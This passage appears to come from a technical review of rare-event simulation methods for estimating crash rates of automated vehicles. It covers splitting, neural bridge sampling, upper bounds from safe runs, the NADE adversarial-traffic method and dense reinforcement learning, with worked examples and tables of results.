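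The tester starts with 1,000 runs from the baseline, of which about 100 pass the first level. Making ten copies of each brings the total back to 1,000. Because the copies are identical, the tester changes each one slightly, for example by making the car ahead brake a little later. The tester keeps a change only if the new run still passes the level, and an acceptance rule keeps the scenarios in the proportions they would have under the baseline. After several such changes, the tester has 1,000 different scenarios that all pass the first level. About 100 of them pass the second, and the tester repeats the process with those.

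If the scenarios at each level were independent, 1,000 per level would give a relative standard error of √(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or about 23 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 5,400 scenarios per level. Each small change to a scenario requires another run, so with ten changes per scenario at each of the five later levels, the total is about 275,000 runs, compared with 100 million for crude Monte Carlo.

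The tester doesn't have to choose a family of distributions, and there are no weights to degenerate. The concern is instead whether the copies have moved far enough apart. If they haven't, 1,000 scenarios may contain little more information than the handful of early runs they descend from.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels with a gradual penalty. Let d(x) be the distance between a scenario's danger score and the crash threshold, with d(x) = 0 for a crash. At stage k, they sample scenarios with a density proportional to

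f(x) e^(−β d(x)),

where β rises from stage to stage. When β is zero this is the baseline distribution, and as β grows the safe scenarios fade out until almost only crashes remain. The method chooses each increase in β from the latest runs. The crash probability is again a product, this time of the ratios between the total masses of successive densities, multiplied by a final correction for the safe scenarios still present at the last stage.

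Because the penalty is gradual, the method can guide its small changes to a scenario with the gradient, the direction in which danger increases fastest. It balances this against the baseline distribution, which favours ordinary traffic. The "bridge" is an intermediate density between two neighbouring stages that makes the ratio of their masses easier to estimate. The estimate is accurate when the stages overlap. Sinha and colleagues increase the overlap by training a neural network to map each stage's scenarios onto the same standard bell curve, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

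They compared the methods using equal budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. The errors below are root-mean-square relative errors over ten trials, calculated from their reported squared errors.

| Problem | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 per million | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 per million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
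| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 per million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 per million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, driver A | about 25 per million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, driver B | about 9.5 per million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did well on the rockets, where the random input was 100 numbers describing gusts of wind, so a large number of dimensions does not by itself make the method fail. It did worse than crude Monte Carlo on the hill, because the failures occupy a thin, sharply curved region that small random changes explore badly. It hardly helped in the racing game. The two drivers there had nearly the same average score, 903 and 899, so comparing averages would not have shown that one failed badly more than twice as often as the other.

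The racing game is the closest of these problems to road driving, but it is still very different, because its random input is 24 numbers that shape the track and there is no other traffic. Its graphics engine provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical approximation to the score and took gradients from that. A tester with a black-box car would have to do the same. Sinha and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of simulations needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the failure probability. Going from one in a million to one in 100 million would then multiply that number by 1.8, compared with 100 for crude Monte Carlo. But this prediction holds in the limit of many scenarios, each given enough small changes that it no longer depends on its starting point.

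### Searches that find crashes without a rate

Much of the work on testing automated vehicles has the simpler goal of finding a crash, which researchers call *falsification*. In *adaptive stress testing*, a well-known example, a learning algorithm controls a background agent and receives a reward for causing danger. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a version in which the algorithm steers a pedestrian across a road, one command at a time, to maximise the risk that the simulator reports. The reward usually also favours likely actions, so the search tends towards plausible crashes.

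Finding the most likely crash does not give the crash rate, which depends on the total probability of all the paths that end in a crash. Suppose a pedestrian makes 12 decisions with ten equally likely options each, so each path has a probability of one in a trillion. If a car crashes on a million of those paths, its crash probability is one in a million, compared with one in a billion for a car that crashes on only a thousand. A search for the most likely crash would return a path with the same probability for both cars. The tester also can't estimate the crash rate by counting the crashes found during the search, because the algorithm kept changing its behaviour to produce more of them and nobody recorded how probable it had made each one.

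Sinha and colleagues point out that it is trivial to show that failures exist in settings such as city driving. Formal verification, a method for proving that a system has no failures, requires access to the system's inner workings and covers only the conditions in the proof. Sinha and colleagues experimented with a hill-climbing car whose controller other researchers had formally verified for starts from rest. When the car started with a very small random speed, it failed 16 times in a million.

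Failure searches still provide useful starting points for estimation. A tester can build a sampling distribution around each kind of crash a search finds, then use importance weights to recover the crash rate.

### Can an adaptive method miss a whole type of crash?

In the earlier example with two dangers, the tester overlooked Y and reported half the true crash probability with a narrow confidence interval. An adaptive method can make the same mistake. Suppose Y describes a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, so that it lowers the time to collision only in runs that end in a collision. In the first round of the cross-entropy method, the most dangerous tenth of the runs are those with a large X. Refitting raises the mean of X but not of Y, and later rounds do the same. Splitting also copies only the runs with a large X. Both methods converge on a crash probability of one in a million,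 when the true probability is two in a million.

Even with a good danger score, a sampler can miss failures if its family of distributions is too simple. In a test by Arief and colleagues with two separate failure regions, one sampler found only one region because it used a single normal distribution, which could not cover both. Splitting doesn't use such a family, but its estimate on the same problem was still 30 to 40 percent too low. This is probably because small changes rarely move a scenario past the safe scenarios between the two regions, so the share of copies in each region depends on which early runs happened to survive.

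A more flexible family of distributions can help, but it can still underestimate the probability of failure. A mixture of two normal distributions worked well in that test, which had two regions. In a later test, Arief and colleagues counted any point far enough from the origin in five dimensions as a failure, which had a probability of about 12 in a billion. Mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions all underestimated this probability, even though their estimated errors were small. Adding components brought the estimates closer to the true value, but a tester who didn't know that value would not have known when to stop.

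Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, organised the search by driving behaviour. They classified each cut-in by which of three goals the driver respects: keeping a safe gap, keeping a safe time to collision and making fast progress. This gives eight named behaviours, such as cutting in fast and close with a short time to collision. Their search was 33 percent faster than the cross-entropy method. It also records the highest crash probability found for each behaviour, which can help an engineer notice a behaviour that has hardly been tried. But the final sampling distribution concentrates on the most dangerous behaviour, and the method misses any danger outside the eight.

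A tester can also compare the weighted estimate with crude Monte Carlo at a threshold common enough for both. This comparison is a little worrying in the figures from O'Kelly and colleagues. At 0.19 seconds, the weighted estimate is 19 percent below the one from 1.3 million crude runs, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. It is also lower at 0.15 and 0.20 seconds. For the camera-based system, the weighted estimate is lower at all four thresholds reported, and at 0.24 seconds it is less than half the crude one (190 against 432 per million). These comparisons are not independent, because the thresholds share the same runs. Chance could explain some of the pattern, but a missed region or a few unsampled large weights would produce the same pattern. The check takes little extra work and is worth making, though it can't reveal a type of crash that appears only at the rarest thresholds.

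### An upper bound from safe runs

As a remedy, Arief and colleagues proposed estimating an upper bound on the crash probability instead of the probability itself. They give a proof for this method, which assumes what they call *orthogonal monotonicity*: if a scenario causes a crash, so does any scenario at least as extreme in every variable.

Under that assumption, if the car survives X = 12 and Y = 12, it must also survive every scenario in which neither variable exceeds 12. Each safe run therefore rules out crashes in a rectangular box of scenarios. The tester takes the union of these boxes and treats everything outside it as a possible crash. This *outer approximation* contains every real crash, so its probability is at least the crash probability. In the example, the box up to 12 gives an upper bound of about 12 in a million, six times the true rate.

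The bound also overestimates the crash rate, rather than underestimating it, when the tester has overlooked Y. In 1,850 runs that leave Y at its baseline, the largest value of Y is typically about 8. No safe run rules out crashes at larger values, so the bound has to include the whole probability that Y exceeds 8, which is more than 300 in a million. That is over 150 times the true rate and useless as an estimate, but it shows the tester that something is unexplored.

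With many variables, the union of boxes has a jagged surface with thousands of corners. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe runs from crashes, then shift its decision threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. An optimisation program finds the *dominating points*, the most likely scenarios in each part of the remaining outer region. The sampling distribution is a mixture with one component centred on each dominating point. The tester now estimates the probability of the outer region, so this stage requires no further driving simulations, only a check of whether each draw falls inside that region.

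In the car-following test, the 15 random inputs are the lead driver's throttle changes, one every four seconds for a minute. The network reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. About 1,000 simulations, or 400 seconds of computing, were enough to judge whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. Crude Monte Carlo would take an estimated 3.7 months.

Monotonicity is plausible for car-following, since harder braking by the car ahead seldom makes things safer. Arief and colleagues plotted five of the 15 variables in pairs and found the expected pattern, but they describe the problem only as close to monotone. Many other situations are not monotone. For example, a car may hit a pedestrian walking at medium speed but miss a slower one, who reaches the lane after the car has passed, and a faster one, who has crossed before it arrives. After one safe run with a fast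 pedestrian, the method would then treat a whole box of scenarios as safe even though it contains crashes, and the supposed upper bound could be too low. The method also requires a known baseline distribution without heavy tails. The proof in the first version covered normal distributions, and the later version extended it to light-tailed distributions in general. *Achieving Efficiency in Black-Box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-Structuring Importance Samplers* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) does not require monotonicity, but it assumes that the danger score grows in a regular way as scenarios become more extreme.

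Upper bounds are hard to use for comparing two cars, because the safer car may have the looser bound. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* therefore introduces Deep IS, which drops the guarantee of an upper bound. Deep IS also trains a network and samples around dominating points, but it simulates every draw and counts only actual failures. The paper also tightens the guaranteed bound by collecting runs in batches near the edge of the failure region. It tests all of these methods on a car between a vehicle cutting in and a tailgater, and on a traffic-sign classifier with random noise added to every pixel.

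| Method | Cut-in: runs for a 20% error | Cut-in: result ÷ reference | Signs: runs for a 10% error | Signs: result ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 431,000 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep IS | 179,000 | 1.01 | 419,000 | 1.02 |
| Guaranteed bound | 32,000 | 5.33 | 118,000 | 14.26 |
| Guaranteed bound, in batches | 40,000 | 2.49 | 199,000 | 9.54 |

The Deep IS estimates are close to the reference values, but for the driving problem the saving is only a factor of 2.4, not counting the work of training the network. For the signs, the search for dominating points ran for 72 hours and stopped at 100, although many more are known to exist. The method cannot detect whether it left out an important one.

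A sampling distribution may be acceptable even if it misses some of the regions where crashes occur. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overconservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that the usual requirement to cover every region is too strict. If a missed region holds 2 percent of the crash probability, a typical estimate will be about 2 percent too low, which hardly matters, even though the theoretical variance may be enormous. But to rely on this, the tester has to know that the missed regions hold only a small share of the crash probability.

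Crude Monte Carlo is the one check on missed crashes that needs no assumption about the shape of the failure region. If a million baseline runs produce no crash of an unforeseen type, the zero-event rule gives 95 percent confidence that such crashes have a combined probability below 3 in a million. If the estimated crash rate is one in a million and the tester wants to limit the missed part to a tenth of it, the check takes 30 million runs. Estimating the whole rate by crude Monte Carlo with a 10 percent standard error takes 100 million, so the check removes most of the saving from importance sampling. Large savings require the failures to have some structure that makes a run in one scenario informative about others, and for a black-box car the tester has to argue for that structure separately.

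## How can background traffic turn adversarial without distorting the crash rate?

Most crashes depend only on a few decisions by one or two nearby drivers in the last few seconds, and a tester can use this fact without looking inside the car. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) did so in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. Their *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment* (NADE) is simulated traffic that behaves naturally except at selected moments, when one background agent becomes more likely to do something dangerous. The method alters as few decisions as possible because the variance of the crash-rate estimate can grow exponentially with the number altered.

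### The cost of altering every driver

Importance sampling needs about e^D runs, as Chatterjee and Diaconis showed, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampling distribution g from the ideal distribution g*. The same number sets a lower limit on the variance:

relative variance per run ≥ e^D − 1.

*Nonasymptotic bounds for suboptimal importance sampling* (Hartmann and Richter, 2021) gives a short proof that the relative variance is at least e^D − 1. Dividing one run's contribution to the estimate by p gives g*(x)/g(x), which averages 1 over runs drawn from g. The variance of this ratio is its average over crashes in their natural proportions, minus 1. An average of positive numbers is never smaller than the exponential of their average logarithm (Jensen's inequality), and here the average logarithm is D. In the one-variable example with a sampling rate of 1/13.8, e^D was about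 15, so the lower bound is about 14. The actual relative variance was 18.5.

When a tester alters many independent variables, their contributions to D add up, so the exponentials of those contributions multiply. Suppose each variable adds 0.1. For a normally distributed variable, this means its sampling mean is 0.45 standard deviations from the ideal, which is a fairly good match. The table gives the lower limit on the relative variance and the exact value for normal variables, which follows from a formula in Hartmann and Richter.

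| Altered variables | Lower limit on relative variance | Exact value for normal variables | Runs for a 10% relative standard error (normal variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 54 | 5,400 |
| 50 | 147 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 100 | 22,000 | 490 million | 49 billion |

Crude Monte Carlo needs 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a relative standard error of 10%. Importance sampling can need hundreds of times as many runs if the distributions it uses to sample 100 variables are each slightly wrong.

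A few seconds of highway driving can realistically involve a hundred variables. If N background agents each make a decision at each of T time steps, there are N × T decisions to alter. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the eight vehicles nearest the system under test made about 380 decisions per mile, or about 95 over 400 metres.

Most of those decisions don't affect whether the car crashes. For example, a driver three lanes away brakes just as often in runs that end in a crash as in runs that don't, so the ideal distribution for that driver is the natural one. Keeping that distribution adds nothing to D, and changing it would add noise to the weights without producing more crashes.

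Having many variables is therefore harmful only through the total mismatch it causes. For normal variables, Au and Beck found in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (2002) that a sampler centred on the most likely failure points still works in high dimensions if it keeps roughly the original spread, but that samplers fitted to a preliminary batch of random failures generally do not. Feng and colleagues cite the paper for a broader claim, that importance sampling works only in low dimensions.

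*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) handles a problem with 4,000 random inputs, including a version in which the event's probability is below one in a million. Its best samplers become more precise as the event becomes rarer, but they require the gradient of the outcome with respect to every input, a smooth boundary between failure and safety, and a single most likely way to fail. A tester with a black-box car in traffic can't count on any of these and has to find the important decisions another way.

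### How NADE chooses a driver and a moment

The baseline distribution comes from two University of Michigan projects that recorded ordinary driving with instrumented cars. Feng and colleagues kept only highway driving in daylight on dry roads, at 20 to 40 metres per second (about 45 to 90 miles per hour). This left them with more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

Feng and colleagues divided driving into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes with one vehicle alongside. Each vehicle has 33 possible manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations from −4 to +2 metres per second squared. The *state*, s, is the positions and speeds of the vehicles. For each state, they counted how often the recorded drivers chose each manoeuvre, u, and used that frequency as the manoeuvre's *natural probability*, P(u|s). Each background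 agent draws a manoeuvre from these probabilities once every simulated second.

NADE also requires an estimate of how dangerous each manoeuvre is. The *manoeuvre challenge* is the probability that the system under test will crash with the agent if the agent makes that manoeuvre. This probability is unknown for a black-box car, so Feng and colleagues estimated it with a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in for the system under test. They built the surrogate from two standard traffic-engineering formulas, one for how hard to accelerate or brake behind another vehicle and one for when to change lanes. They added randomness to the lane changes because they could not know what a real system would do.

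They used reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error from rewards, to compute the challenge when one vehicle follows another. The algorithm received a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe outcome, so the expected reward after a manoeuvre is the probability that it eventually leads to a crash. The state had only three numbers (speed, gap and speed difference), and the computation took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For lane changes, they looked one second ahead, listed the combinations of moves that would put the two vehicles in the same lane, and took the crash probability from the car-following results.

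NADE multiplies the two probabilities to get the *criticality* of a manoeuvre:

V(u|s) = P(u|s) × challenge(u, s).

A manoeuvre has zero criticality, V, if it is harmless or if no recorded driver made it in that state. The sum of V over all of an agent's manoeuvres is the agent's total criticality, C, which is the estimated probability that the agent and the system under test will crash, starting from the current state.

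Every second, NADE computes C for each nearby agent. The agent with the largest value becomes the *principal other vehicle*, provided that the value exceeds a threshold, which can be zero. A second with a principal other vehicle is a *critical moment*. The principal vehicle then draws its manoeuvre from a mixture:

q(u|s) = ε P(u|s) + (1 − ε) V(u|s)/C.

All other agents keep their natural probabilities, and at ordinary moments every agent does. If the challenge values were exact, V/C would be the ideal sampling distribution for that one decision. Xu and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses the same ratio for every action. Including a share ε of natural behaviour makes q a defensive mixture, like Hesterberg's, which protects the estimate when the surrogate model is wrong.

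### One critical moment in numbers

Suppose the system under test is in the middle lane, and an agent is slightly ahead of it in the left lane. The agent has three manoeuvres instead of 33 to keep the arithmetic short, and all the probabilities are invented.

If the agent cuts in, the surrogate model stays in its lane with a probability of 0.9. The car-following results give a 0.1 chance of a crash in that case, so the challenge is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the agent slows down in its own lane, a crash is possible only if the surrogate model moves left into that lane, behind the agent. The probability of that move is 0.01 and the chance of a crash is again 0.1, so the challenge is 0.001. If the agent holds its speed, the gap is large enough to avoid a crash, so the challenge is zero. The tester sets ε to 0.5.

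| Manoeuvre | Natural probability P | Challenge | Criticality V | V/C | Altered probability q | Weight P/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Slow down | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.00009 | 0.9 | 0.4505 | 0.0022 |

The total criticality C is 0.0001, so in natural traffic about one such moment in 10,000 leads to a crash. With the altered probabilities, about one in 25 does. The agent now cuts in 450 times as often, so each crash after a cut-in counts as 1/450 of a crash. With this weighting, the estimate is still 0.0001 on average.

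A longer run may contain several critical moments, possibly with different principal vehicles. Its importance weight is the product of P/q over those moments, because every other decision has a ratio of exactly 1. If the agent cuts in with a weight of 0.0022 and then brakes hard at the next critical moment with a weight of 0.05, a crash in that run counts as 0.00011 crashes.

The same multiplication weakens the defensive mixture's protection. Hesterberg's version picks the sampling distribution once per run, so no run can have a weight above 1/α, where α is the share of runs sampled naturally. NADE picks again at each critical moment, so the limit for a run with k critical moments is (1/ε)^k. With five critical moments, the largest possible weight is 32 if ε is 0.5 and 100,000 if ε is 0.1. Such weights arise when the principal vehicle repeatedly makes manoeuvres that the surrogate model rates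 as harmless and the car crashes anyway.

A large ε is also a problem when a crash requires dangerous choices at several critical moments in a row, because the natural share interrupts many of those sequences. Even with a perfect surrogate model, the relative variance can approach (1/(1−ε))^k − 1, where k is the number of critical moments. For five moments, this is 31 if ε is 0.5 but only 0.7 if ε is 0.1. Both problems grow with the number of critical moments, which is another reason to have few of them.

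### Why the estimate is unbiased, and when it is precise

The estimate is unbiased because ε is above zero, so any manoeuvre with a positive natural probability also has a positive altered probability. This satisfies the support condition even if the surrogate model is useless. It also covers crashes with three or more vehicles, which can still occur because the other agents still behave naturally.

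An error in the mixture formula could therefore bias the whole test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's altered distribution as a weighted average of natural behaviour and criticality, but the formula it prints, ε V/C with ε set to 3,000, has no term for natural behaviour. With this formula, the probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1, and every manoeuvre that the surrogate model scores as harmless becomes impossible. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but anyone implementing the method should use the 2021 formula.

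Precision is a separate matter, which Feng and colleagues address in their Theorem 1. Let x_c be the altered decisions, g_c their sampling distribution and g*_c the ideal one. The variance of one run's contribution is then

σ² = p² χ²(g*_c ‖ g_c) + L.

The χ² divergence is the average squared difference between g*_c/g_c and 1. It measures how badly the tester chose the probabilities of the altered decisions. It is at least e^(D_c) − 1, where D_c is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for those decisions alone. This is the earlier bound applied to a handful of decisions instead of 95. The leftover variance L comes from everything the tester did not alter, and it is zero if the altered decisions determine whether there is a crash.

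Feng and colleagues conclude that the method solves the problem of high dimensions, but it does so only when L is small. In the worked example, χ² is about 0.98, so the altered probabilities are close to ideal, but L divided by p² is about 200. Slowing down accounts for about nine tenths of that. It leads to a crash only once in 1,000 times, but each of those crashes weighs about 80 times as much as a crash after a cut-in. For a 10 percent relative standard error, the tester would need about 20,000 runs, while crude Monte Carlo would need a million. The method therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of only 50, even though it makes crashes 400 times as common.

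NADE reduces L by intervening again in the following seconds, for example by making the agent brake after cutting in. Each extra intervention leaves less to chance but adds another decision that the tester may alter badly. The theorem accounts for both effects but does not guarantee that their sum is small. The size of the sum depends on how much of the danger comes from a few decisions and whether the surrogate model identifies them.

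Feng and colleagues argue that few decisions matter, citing American crash records for 2018, in which about 91.5 percent of fatal injuries occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles. This figure only partly supports their choice of a single principal vehicle, because in a single-vehicle crash, such as a car running off the road, there may be no other vehicle to make adversarial.

The theorem also assumes that the altered decisions are independent of all the others. Feng and colleagues use this assumption in the proof when they draw the altered decisions from the new distribution and the rest from their natural one. In the simulation, altered and unaltered decisions affect each other. An agent may become the principal vehicle because the vehicle ahead of it braked a second earlier, and once it cuts in, the drivers behind it respond. The theorem is therefore only an approximate guide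 to the precision of a NADE test. The estimate is still unbiased, because that result follows from multiplying the probability ratios one step at a time, which doesn't require independence.

### What happened on the simulated highway

Feng and colleagues tested two driving systems in runs of 400 metres. The first was rule-based and used the same two formulas as the surrogate model with different settings, such as a gap of 1.2 seconds to the vehicle ahead instead of 1.5. The second was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for driving fast and a rule against any manoeuvre that would cause an immediate crash.

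NADE altered only a small share of the manoeuvres made by nearby vehicles, 1.7 percent in tests of the rule-based system and 1.5 percent in tests of the neural network. It intervened about 6.5 and 5.4 times per mile respectively, which amounts to one or two altered decisions per run, out of about 90. In 2,000 kilometres of natural traffic, neither system had a crash or a close cut-in, but both events were common over the same distance in NADE.

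Feng and colleagues counted the runs needed to reach a 90 percent confidence interval with a relative half-width of 0.3. This corresponds to a relative standard error of about 18 percent, so the estimates are fairly rough. Reducing that error to 10 percent would take about 3.3 times as many runs with either method. The table gives the results from their text, followed by the averages of ten repeated tests at three values of ε. The figures in brackets are the reductions compared with crude Monte Carlo.

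| | Rule-based system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash in the simulated traffic | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Runs with crude Monte Carlo | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs with NADE, from the text | 87,400 (about 500×) | 23,200 (about 6,000×) |
| Average of ten tests, ε = 0.1 | 185,000 (240×) | 9,400 (15,000×) |
| Average of ten tests, ε = 0.3 | 152,000 (290×) | 2,270 (62,000×) |
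| Average of ten tests, ε = 0.5 | 114,000 (385×) | 6,010 (23,000×) |

For the rule-based system, the two sets of results agree reasonably well. For the neural network, the text reports a 6,000-fold reduction, while the averages imply between 15,000-fold and 62,000-fold. A final report to the US Department of Transportation, *DeepScenario* by Liu and Feng (2023), repeats both sets of numbers without reconciling them. (This Feng is Yiheng Feng, a co-author of the 2021 paper, and not Shuo Feng, its first author.)

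One set could contain an error, or the number of runs could vary a lot from test to test. A test that stops as soon as its measured half-width falls below 0.3 can stop too early, because the half-width can understate the uncertainty until a run with a large weight occurs. Either way, the reduction for this system is at least in the thousands.

The computing time fell by similar factors, so choosing the principal vehicle adds little computation. On 500 processor cores, crude Monte Carlo took 19 hours for the rule-based system and 65 hours for the neural network. NADE took 3 to 5 minutes for the rule-based system and 4 to 17 seconds for the neural network.

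NADE worked much better for the neural network, which is surprising because the surrogate model belongs to the same family as the rule-based system. The rule-based system also did best with the largest ε tested, even though a good surrogate model should need less protection from natural sampling. Feng and colleagues attribute the differences in the best ε to errors in the estimated challenge, which vary between systems. Similar formulas may therefore be a poor guide to whether a surrogate model will predict the right dangers, though it is hard to tell from only two systems.

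About 4.6 percent of the neural network's NADE runs ended in a crash, nearly 300,000 times the natural rate. On average, each of these crashes counted as about 3.5 millionths of a crash in the estimate. The number of runs needed falls by a much smaller factor than 300,000 because the crashes have unequal weights and a few of them dominate the estimate.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether NADE gives the right mix of crashes, since an adversarial driver might cause crashes that rarely happen in ordinary traffic. They sorted the neural network's crashes into five types: the car hits a vehicle from behind, a vehicle hits the car from behind, or the two sideswipe each other because the car, the other vehicle or both changed lanes. After weighting, the rate of each type matched the rate in natural traffic to within the precision of the test.

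This is the comparison with crude Monte Carlo that the previous section recommended, and it is better evidence than a match in the total, where errors in different types could cancel out. But the five types are broad enough that errors could also cancel out within one. A rear-end crash can follow a reckless cut-in or ordinary braking, and the check could miss that one of these was too rare and the other too common. The check was also possible only because the network crashed often enough for crude Monte Carlo to measure, so nobody could repeat it in full for a car that crashes once in a billion miles.

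Engineers can also use the weights to identify which crashes are more likely to happen in ordinary traffic, since these have larger weights. A crash with a very small weight usually needed unlikely behaviour from other drivers. In one crash Feng and colleagues describe, an agent cut in from the left, the car swerved left to avoid it, and the agent moved back to the left at the same time.

### What this traffic leaves out

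All these results concern the crash rate in the simulated baseline traffic, which Feng and colleagues simplified considerably. Each agent makes one decision per second and completes a lane change within that second. Real lane changes usually take several seconds, during which the driver can turn back and others can react. The simulation leaves out dangers that arise and pass within a second, and may exaggerate how suddenly a vehicle can appear in front of the car.

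The agents also decide simultaneously and independently of one another. Two real drivers heading for the same gap may notice each other's indicators, and one will usually give way. In the simulation, the agents can coordinate only after one of them has moved.

The manoeuvre probabilities depend only on the current state, so the model can underestimate the risk from distraction that lasts several seconds. Suppose a driver approaching slower traffic has a 1 percent chance of failing to brake in any given second. If the seconds are independent, the chance of not braking for five seconds is one in 10 billion. But if one driver in 10,000 is looking at a phone for the whole five seconds, the real chance is at least a million times higher. Importance sampling would reproduce this error. Liu and colleagues now include such lapses in the baseline by giving each vehicle a chance of ignoring one of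 its six nearest neighbours for a set time.

Their version still has only one principal vehicle at a time. Different agents can take that role in successive seconds, and in one of the 2021 crashes the car avoided one vehicle that cut in and then hit another. But NADE doesn't make two vehicles dangerous in the same second. Suppose agents on both sides of the car each have a 0.001 chance of cutting in, as in the worked example. Altering one makes a simultaneous cut-in 450 times as common, while altering both would make it about 200,000 times as common. Dangers of this kind do occur in simulated traffic. In the Interstate 80 tests by O'Kelly and colleagues, the search led to several vehicles boxing the car in. Feng and colleagues say the method is straightforward to extend to several principal vehicles. This is true of the formulas, but each additional altered decision brings back some of the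 variance NADE was designed to avoid.

The 2021 tests included no intersections, pedestrians, rain or darkness. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has since extended NADE to city streets with intersections and roundabouts. *TeraSim* (2025) describes the simulation platform used in that work, which adjusts the probability of dangerous events with dense reinforcement learning, a training method that concentrates on the critical moments. The paper reports speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

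Both systems in the 2021 tests also received the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles around them, so their crashes were all failures of decision-making. The estimated rates leave out crashes caused by a camera or lidar missing something. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that NADE could also cover perception if testers could measure how hard a scene is to perceive and find a few critical variables to alter, such as weather conditions.

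A good estimate also depends on choosing the right background vehicle to make dangerous. NADE chooses it using a surrogate model that predicts the tested car's behaviour without any observations of that car. If the car has a weakness that the surrogate lacks, the resulting crashes remain about as rare as in natural traffic, and a short test will probably miss them. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) warns that a sampling distribution poorly suited to the car can lead to "catastrophic failures" of the test.

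## How do background agents learn when to create danger, and what if they misjudge the car?

In NADE, the tester sets in advance how strongly the principal vehicle favours dangerous manoeuvres, and in the 2021 tests the best setting differed between the two cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the setting at each critical moment. The network learned nothing with the usual reinforcement learning method, so they had to change how the method uses its data.

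### Why ordinary training gets stuck

After each batch of runs, a typical reinforcement learning algorithm computes how to change the network's parameters to make each decision it made more likely. It multiplies each change by the reward that followed the decision, then averages the results. This average is the *policy gradient*, and the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction.

A driver's decision usually has no effect on whether the car crashes. The products for such a moment average zero, because the probabilities of the manoeuvres always add up to 1 and raising one lowers the others, but the individual products are not zero. Practical algorithms evaluate each decision using a second network that predicts the reward still to come, rather than using the final reward. At the start of training, these predictions are random numbers. Millions of uneventful moments therefore add random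 numbers to the gradient, which obscure the contributions of the few moments that matter.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) described a related problem in training the car itself. If an accident has probability p, the penalty for it must be much larger than 1/p to affect what the car learns. A penalty that large makes the variance of the reward much larger than 1/p too, which means more than a million for a one-in-a-million accident.

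Feng and colleagues demonstrated the failure by training a network to find crashes. The network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and chose one of NADE's 33 manoeuvres for each of them every tenth of a second, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. It received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise. With a standard training algorithm, its reward never rose above the starting level.

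### What dense reinforcement learning leaves out

*Dense reinforcement learning* trains on the same simulations but uses only the states in which a decision could matter:

1. Simulate a batch of runs and compute the criticality of every state, using the same kind of estimate as NADE.
2. Delete the uncritical states. A run without any critical state drops out altogether.
3. Join up the remaining states of each run, as if each one followed directly from the last.
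4. Pass the final reward back along this shortened chain and update the network from these states only.

In one crash the method found, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle moved into the gap and hit it. Ordinary training has to pass credit for the crash back through 28 uneventful steps to reach the cut-in. The shortened chain leaves out those steps, so the second manoeuvre comes directly after the cut-in.

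The method keeps near misses as well as crashes for training. Liu and Feng explain that the gradient compares what goes wrong with what goes right, so training on crashes alone would distort it. They add that much of a crash run may be uninformative because nothing dangerous happens until a vehicle makes an adversarial move.

A state is uncritical if the expected reward is the same whatever the agent does. Deleting such states leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the reason given above. Feng and colleagues also prove that its variance falls at least in proportion to the share of states kept, under the same assumption as Liu and Feng's theorem on rarity. In the crash search, the method deleted 99.3 percent of the steps, so the variance should fall by a factor of about 140. The network then learned to cause crashes, in one case by having three vehicles surround the car.

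In practice nobody knows which states are critical, so training has to use the criticality estimate in place of the definition. If the estimate misses a dangerous state, training never uses the data from that state.

### What the network controls and how it is rewarded

Estimating a crash rate requires a different reward from finding crashes. Feng and colleagues also limited the network to outputting one number, the probability a, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the principal vehicle makes its adversarial manoeuvre. The criticality formula still picks the vehicle and the manoeuvre. The principal vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability, 1 − a, in their natural proportions, and all other vehicles behave naturally.

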